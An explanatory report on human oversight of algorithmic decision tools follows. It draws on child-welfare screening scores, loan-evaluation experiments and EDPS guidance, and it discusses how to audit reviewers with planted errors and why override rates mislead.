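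In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave new software to the call screeners who decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The software uses public records about the family to estimate the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again, and shows the highest estimate as a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the case counts as "mandatory", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

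The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. They analysed 11,802 reports in which the screener had a real choice.

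Screeners often avoided errors of omission. When they saw a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of cases, compared with around 30% when a score in that range was correct or too high. Investigators later accepted more than half of the first group for services, but only 15% of the second. Among cases that should have been mandatory investigations, screeners investigated about the same share no matter how low the tool's score was.

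Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Below the top scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount inflated ones. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides. The 57% is not an error rate, because a family with an inflated score could still need a visit for reasons the software didn't consider.

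Besides the score, the screeners knew what the caller had said and could open the county's own records, which contained the correct family history even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to decide without a score. Anyone who judged the call and the records on their merits would depart from a wrong score more often than from a right one, so the screeners didn't have to notice the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

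This was a study of past decisions, and the fault did not affect cases at random. Some recalculated scores also differed because the facts had changed, for example when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator. The figures are therefore good evidence that the screeners did not follow the tool blindly, but a less precise measure of how many errors they caught.

### A randomised trial in another county

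Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar score in another American county. In a trial of 4,681 cases, they randomly chose which families' scores child-protection teams could consult. About 170 workers took part, in teams of about five. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available and were free to ignore it.

Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate children with high scores more often. Notes from the discussions suggest that the tool, which summarised a family's history, gave workers more time to consider recent changes and other facts outside the score. The gains were largest in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

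Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They simulated this comparison because letting the algorithm decide real cases was legally and practically impossible. Five professionals discussed each family, which is far more scrutiny than a bank gives a refused payment.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though they tended to do better than either alone where people working alone outperformed the AI.

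### Disagreement in loan evaluations

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, each evaluator made a decision, saw the algorithm's recommendation and then made a final decision. The researchers tested four combinations, varying how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

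Final decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from the fairly few cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

Evaluators more often disagreed correctly with the algorithm when its output contradicted itself. In an invented example, the algorithm recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's steady income and clean repayment record as its main reasons. By contrast, *The Power of Disagreement* reports that differences between how people and algorithms make decisions led to more disagreement but did not improve the results.

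The joint decisions rejected fewer qualified borrowers without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. Lu describes this result as fairer, but the result does not show that lenders treated men and women, or any other groups, more equally.

Other evidence from lenders is mixed. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied a large European savings bank and did not find the inefficient overrides of AI investment advice that some people feared. But *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment on car loans, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. A lender would therefore need a better reason to use human review than a general belief that a second opinion helps.

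### Deciding before seeing the output

A reviewer who records her decision before seeing the software's answer cannot simply adopt that answer as her own, and the record shows whether the answer changed her mind. All the evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* worked this way, so the experiment shows that the procedure can produce good results, but not how much better it works than showing the recommendation immediately.

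The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says in its report on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), that delaying the AI's output can reduce automation bias. It gives the example of radiologists who make an initial judgement before they see the AI's.

This procedure requires a person to judge every case in full. In the invented example of 830 flagged payments, this would take at least 138 hours at ten minutes a case, so the software would save the reviewers no time. A bank could reserve the procedure for expensive decisions or for a random sample. Reviewers may also become too attached to their first answer, which would replace one bias with another.

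### When explanations help

An explanation can reveal a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Wang, Zhang and Lu found that showing the algorithm's reasons made the collaboration more valuable when evaluators had rich information about an applicant, but less valuable when they had little. A reviewer with the full file can check whether a stated reason is true, while one with a few basic facts may only be able to judge whether it sounds plausible.

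*1+1>2?*, a 2025 paper by Lu and Zhang, reports a similar result from microlending. Human evaluators significantly reduced the default rate when they had both extensive information and explanations, but added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only one of the two. This supports the first finding but is not an independent replication, since Lu and Zhang worked on both studies.

In a 2021 experiment recounted by the EDPS, researchers gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients and asked them to choose an antidepressant. The clinicians chose less accurately when software recommended the wrong treatment with a simple, easily understood explanation.

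Explanations take time to produce and read, and their benefits can be hard to see in routine statistics. Lu says that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made them better at choosing when to disagree with it, but did not substantially increase how often they disagreed. A manager who tracked only the number of overrides would have concluded that the explanations made little difference.

### Showing uncertainty

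The EDPS recommends that systems display a confidence score, so that reviewers can spend more time on doubtful outputs. This works only if the software's confidence is justified, and in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests it often was not. Reviewers might then check a wrong output with a high score less carefully than they would have without the score.

Less precise output can be more useful to reviewers. In a randomised experiment, 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors approved loans more accurately when they saw an AI's risk signal reduced to broad categories than when they saw the detailed signal or had no AI. Perhaps the categories stopped them from reading too much into small differences. However, an applicant just above a boundary looks much riskier than one just below it, so the lender has to choose the boundaries carefully and revise them when the software or the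 mix of applicants changes.

### Which cases should go to people?

Sending staff only some cases gives them more time for each. Many organisations send the difficult ones, as German banks do with yellow lights, but the evidence for this choice is inconsistent. The child-protection teams improved most on complex cases. In the car-loan experiment, however, people and the algorithm performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's overall advantage must have come from the harder ones.

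The difference may lie in what people could find out. The child-protection workers had a fresh allegation to consider, which the score did not include. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied loans to small businesses and found that loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit easily into a database. So it seems better to send people the cases in which a phone call or a document could change the answer than every case that is difficult for the software.

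Soft information may become less useful as applicants use AI to write about themselves. *From Signal to Noise*, a paper under review that Lu describes on his research page, reports an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. When 15–30% of applicants used a language model, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without more defaults. When 60–75% used one, the applications became too similar to be informative, and the evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions.

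Referring only selected cases to reviewers also leaves the rest unchecked, including those where the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. Checking a random sample of the unreferred cases can reveal such errors, but the EDPS warns that reviewers of a sample often find mistakes only after the decisions have taken effect, and that customers outside the sample may get no help.

### A second reviewer

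Adding a second reviewer does little if both rely on the same output, as Skitka's pairs of students showed. The EDPS recommends that in some settings two reviewers decide independently. A version that takes less staff time brings in the second reviewer only when the first disagrees with the software. This can catch a bad override, but it can't correct an error of commission, because the first reviewer has agreed with the software and no second reviewer is called.

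Review works better if the first reviewer decides without seeing the software's output. A second reviewer can then examine only the cases where the two disagree. Suppose the software gives the wrong yes-or-no answer in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the first reviewer is wrong in 20% of all cases. If their mistakes are independent, the first reviewer will disagree with the software in 80 of its 100 wrong cases and 180 of its 900 right ones, so the second reviewer has 260 cases to examine instead of 1,000. In the other 20 wrong cases, the first reviewer makes the same mistake as the software, so the second reviewer never sees them.

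A field experiment in purchasing suggests that it matters who sees the software's advice. *Gatekeeping AI in Hierarchical Decisions*, a manuscript in preparation that Lu summarises, describes the experiment, which took place at a Chinese environmental technology company. When only managers saw the AI's recommendations, buyers worked harder and managers became more efficient. When buyers saw the recommendations, they relied on them too much, put in less effort and increased costs. Showing the recommendations only to managers might overlook what buyers know, and some of the buyers' extra effort came from feeling monitored.

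### Workload, boredom and practice with errors

Reviewers need enough time to find an error, but published tests of specific workload limits are scarce. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers contributed less when they were mentally tired. This suggests that lenders should limit how many cases each officer handles, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be. Halving each reviewer's cases would mean employing twice as many reviewers or leaving half the cases unchecked.

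More time may not be enough if the work is dull. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check everything, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline marks.

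In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations for three months. The tutors had to review as few as five conversations a week but still found the work repetitive. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference, and the lecturer used it to update the assistant only once. A filter that let them choose conversations made the task more interesting but didn't resolve their uncertainty about the feedback.

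Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to show how people have less reason to make an effort as an AI improves, so a better algorithm may produce worse results when a person works with it.

The EDPS recommends training staff on cases where the system failed, and cites research showing that this can reduce automation bias. It also describes a method from airport security in which software occasionally adds a fictional threat to an X-ray image. The screener immediately learns whether she spotted it. The unpredictable timing of these fictional threats helps her stay attentive even when real ones are rare.

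Training reviewers with examples of the software's mistakes takes time away from real cases and could make them too suspicious of the software. The training should therefore also include outputs that look odd but are correct, so that reviewers practise accepting them.

### Who feels responsible?

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated support can help reviewers without making them feel less responsible. They had 274 online volunteers monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each volunteer with six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and volunteers could also reject all the actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

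Volunteers with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those who had a choice. Having six actions instead of two made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. Volunteers with one action also decided faster and more accurately in the earlier emergencies, because the AI had always left the correct action available. Volunteers rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, so being able to refuse did not make people with one action feel they had a real choice.

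The participants had no relevant expertise, and nobody could get hurt in the simulation. Still, their situation resembles an approval screen that shows one proposed outcome and a button to accept it. A company with such a screen might get fast, accurate decisions while its software works well, but its staff may feel little responsibility when the software fails, whether or not they are to blame.

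Some evidence also comes from professionals in *Responsible Engagement*, a microlending field experiment that is under review and that Lu summarises. A prompt that presented evaluators as the main decision-makers made them feel more responsible, consider the information more deeply and use the AI's recommendations more selectively. It did not make their decisions worse or the work more demanding. That makes the prompt easy to adopt, but it would mislead staff who cannot change the outcome.

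### Twelve wrong assumptions

The EDPS report, published in September 2025, lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers wrong or unreliable.

- Two concern the technology. People assume that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will pass unusual cases to a person.
- Seven concern how people and systems work together. People assume that automation does not influence human judgement, that a decision is not automated if somebody supervises it, and that the supervisor has the authority to decide. They also assume that people and machines work better together, that supervisors have adequate tools for overriding the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.
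- Three concern the supervisors, who supposedly know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that suit the role.

The EDPS illustrates the last point with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because managers set volume targets. In Poland, advisers at job centres could override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories. Heavy workloads, poor training and unclear rules made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or banned it.

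The list is useful for questioning a plan that relies on human review. But most of its examples are failures, so they show that each assumption can be wrong but not how often. The assumption about people and machines held in the loan and child-protection studies, where the combination did work better. The EDPS recommends explainable systems but acknowledges that explanations can increase over-reliance.

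### Fifty planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by deliberately showing them wrong software outputs, as the fault in Allegheny County did by accident. If a bank mixes 50 fictional payments, all wrongly flagged as fraud, into a reviewer's queue and she releases 35 of them, her catch rate is 70%.

A different set of 50 cases would probably have given a slightly different result. Let *p* be the share of planted errors she catches, *n* the number planted and *z* the value 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs between the two values of

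[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* at 0.7 and *n* at 50, the interval is about 56% to 81%. Of the 380 honest customers flagged in the earlier example of 10,000 payments, about 167 would stay refused if the true catch rate were 56%, and about 72 if it were 81%. A larger audit narrows the interval.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
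| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |
| 320 | 224 | 65% to 75% |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 68% to 72% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many cases. At a catch rate near 70%, a bank that wants a margin of *h* on either side needs about 0.81/*h*² planted errors. A margin of five percentage points takes just over 320 cases, or about 54 hours of review at ten minutes each. Detecting a fall in the true rate from 70% to 60% would take more, about 356 planted errors in each of two audits for an 80% chance of noticing.

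Few individual reviewers could handle so many test cases, but a team could share them. The bank would then learn the team's rate, though the interval should be somewhat wider because cases judged by the same person are not fully independent. The bank would also have to remove the planted cases before they triggered a letter or a payment.

The measured catch rate depends on which errors the bank plants. Obvious mistakes inflate it, so it is better to base the test on errors that customers or investigators have found in the past, though these leave out the kinds of error that nobody has discovered. Planting too many errors makes the queue unrealistic, because reviewers stay more alert when they often find something. If one case in 20 is a test, 320 planted errors require a queue of 6,400 cases.

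A reviewer who releases every flagged payment would catch all the planted errors. The audit therefore also needs correct flags, so that the bank can measure how often she wrongly overrides them.

### Why an override rate is not enough

The example of 10,000 payments showed that an override rate means little unless one knows how often the software is wrong. Even then, it does not show whether reviewers override the right cases. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides and *w* the share of right outputs that she overrides, her override rate is

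*ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Each of the following reviewers handles 1,000 cases and overrides 4% of them.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Customers with a wrong outcome after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good software | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Passive reviewer, bad software | 400 | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| Reviewer who overrides at random, good software | 50 | 2 | 38 | 86 |

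An independent estimate of the software's error rate would distinguish the second reviewer from the other two, but not the first from the third, because their software is equally accurate. The third reviewer even makes the results worse, since only 50 customers would have had a wrong outcome without her. The bank needs to know which cases she overrides, and it can find out by giving her a mix of planted errors and correct outputs.

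A widely cited figure from Spain has the same problem. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Even if the software was wrong in exactly 5% of cases, the officers could have corrected all of its errors or none of them.

### Testing again after months of use

A good result in the first week may not last. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. Staff may learn when the software is reliable, but they may also start to follow it automatically or ignore its alerts.

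Wang and Baiocchi separate the immediate effect of receiving help for the first time from a habituation effect, the change that comes with repeated use. The two add up to the overall effect. Suppose reviewers decide 80% of cases correctly without software, 86% when they first use it and 78% after a year. The immediate effect is a gain of 6 percentage points, so a one-week trial would favor using the software. But the habituation effect is a loss of 8 points, which means that overall the software has made decisions slightly worse.

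They also define a skilling effect, which measures how experienced users perform when the software is taken away. If the reviewers in this example decided only 75% of cases correctly without it, they would be 5 percentage points less accurate than they were originally. An organisation can measure this by occasionally asking some reviewers to work without the software and comparing them with colleagues who have never used it. This comparison is impossible once everybody has the software, so the organisation should keep a group without it from the start.
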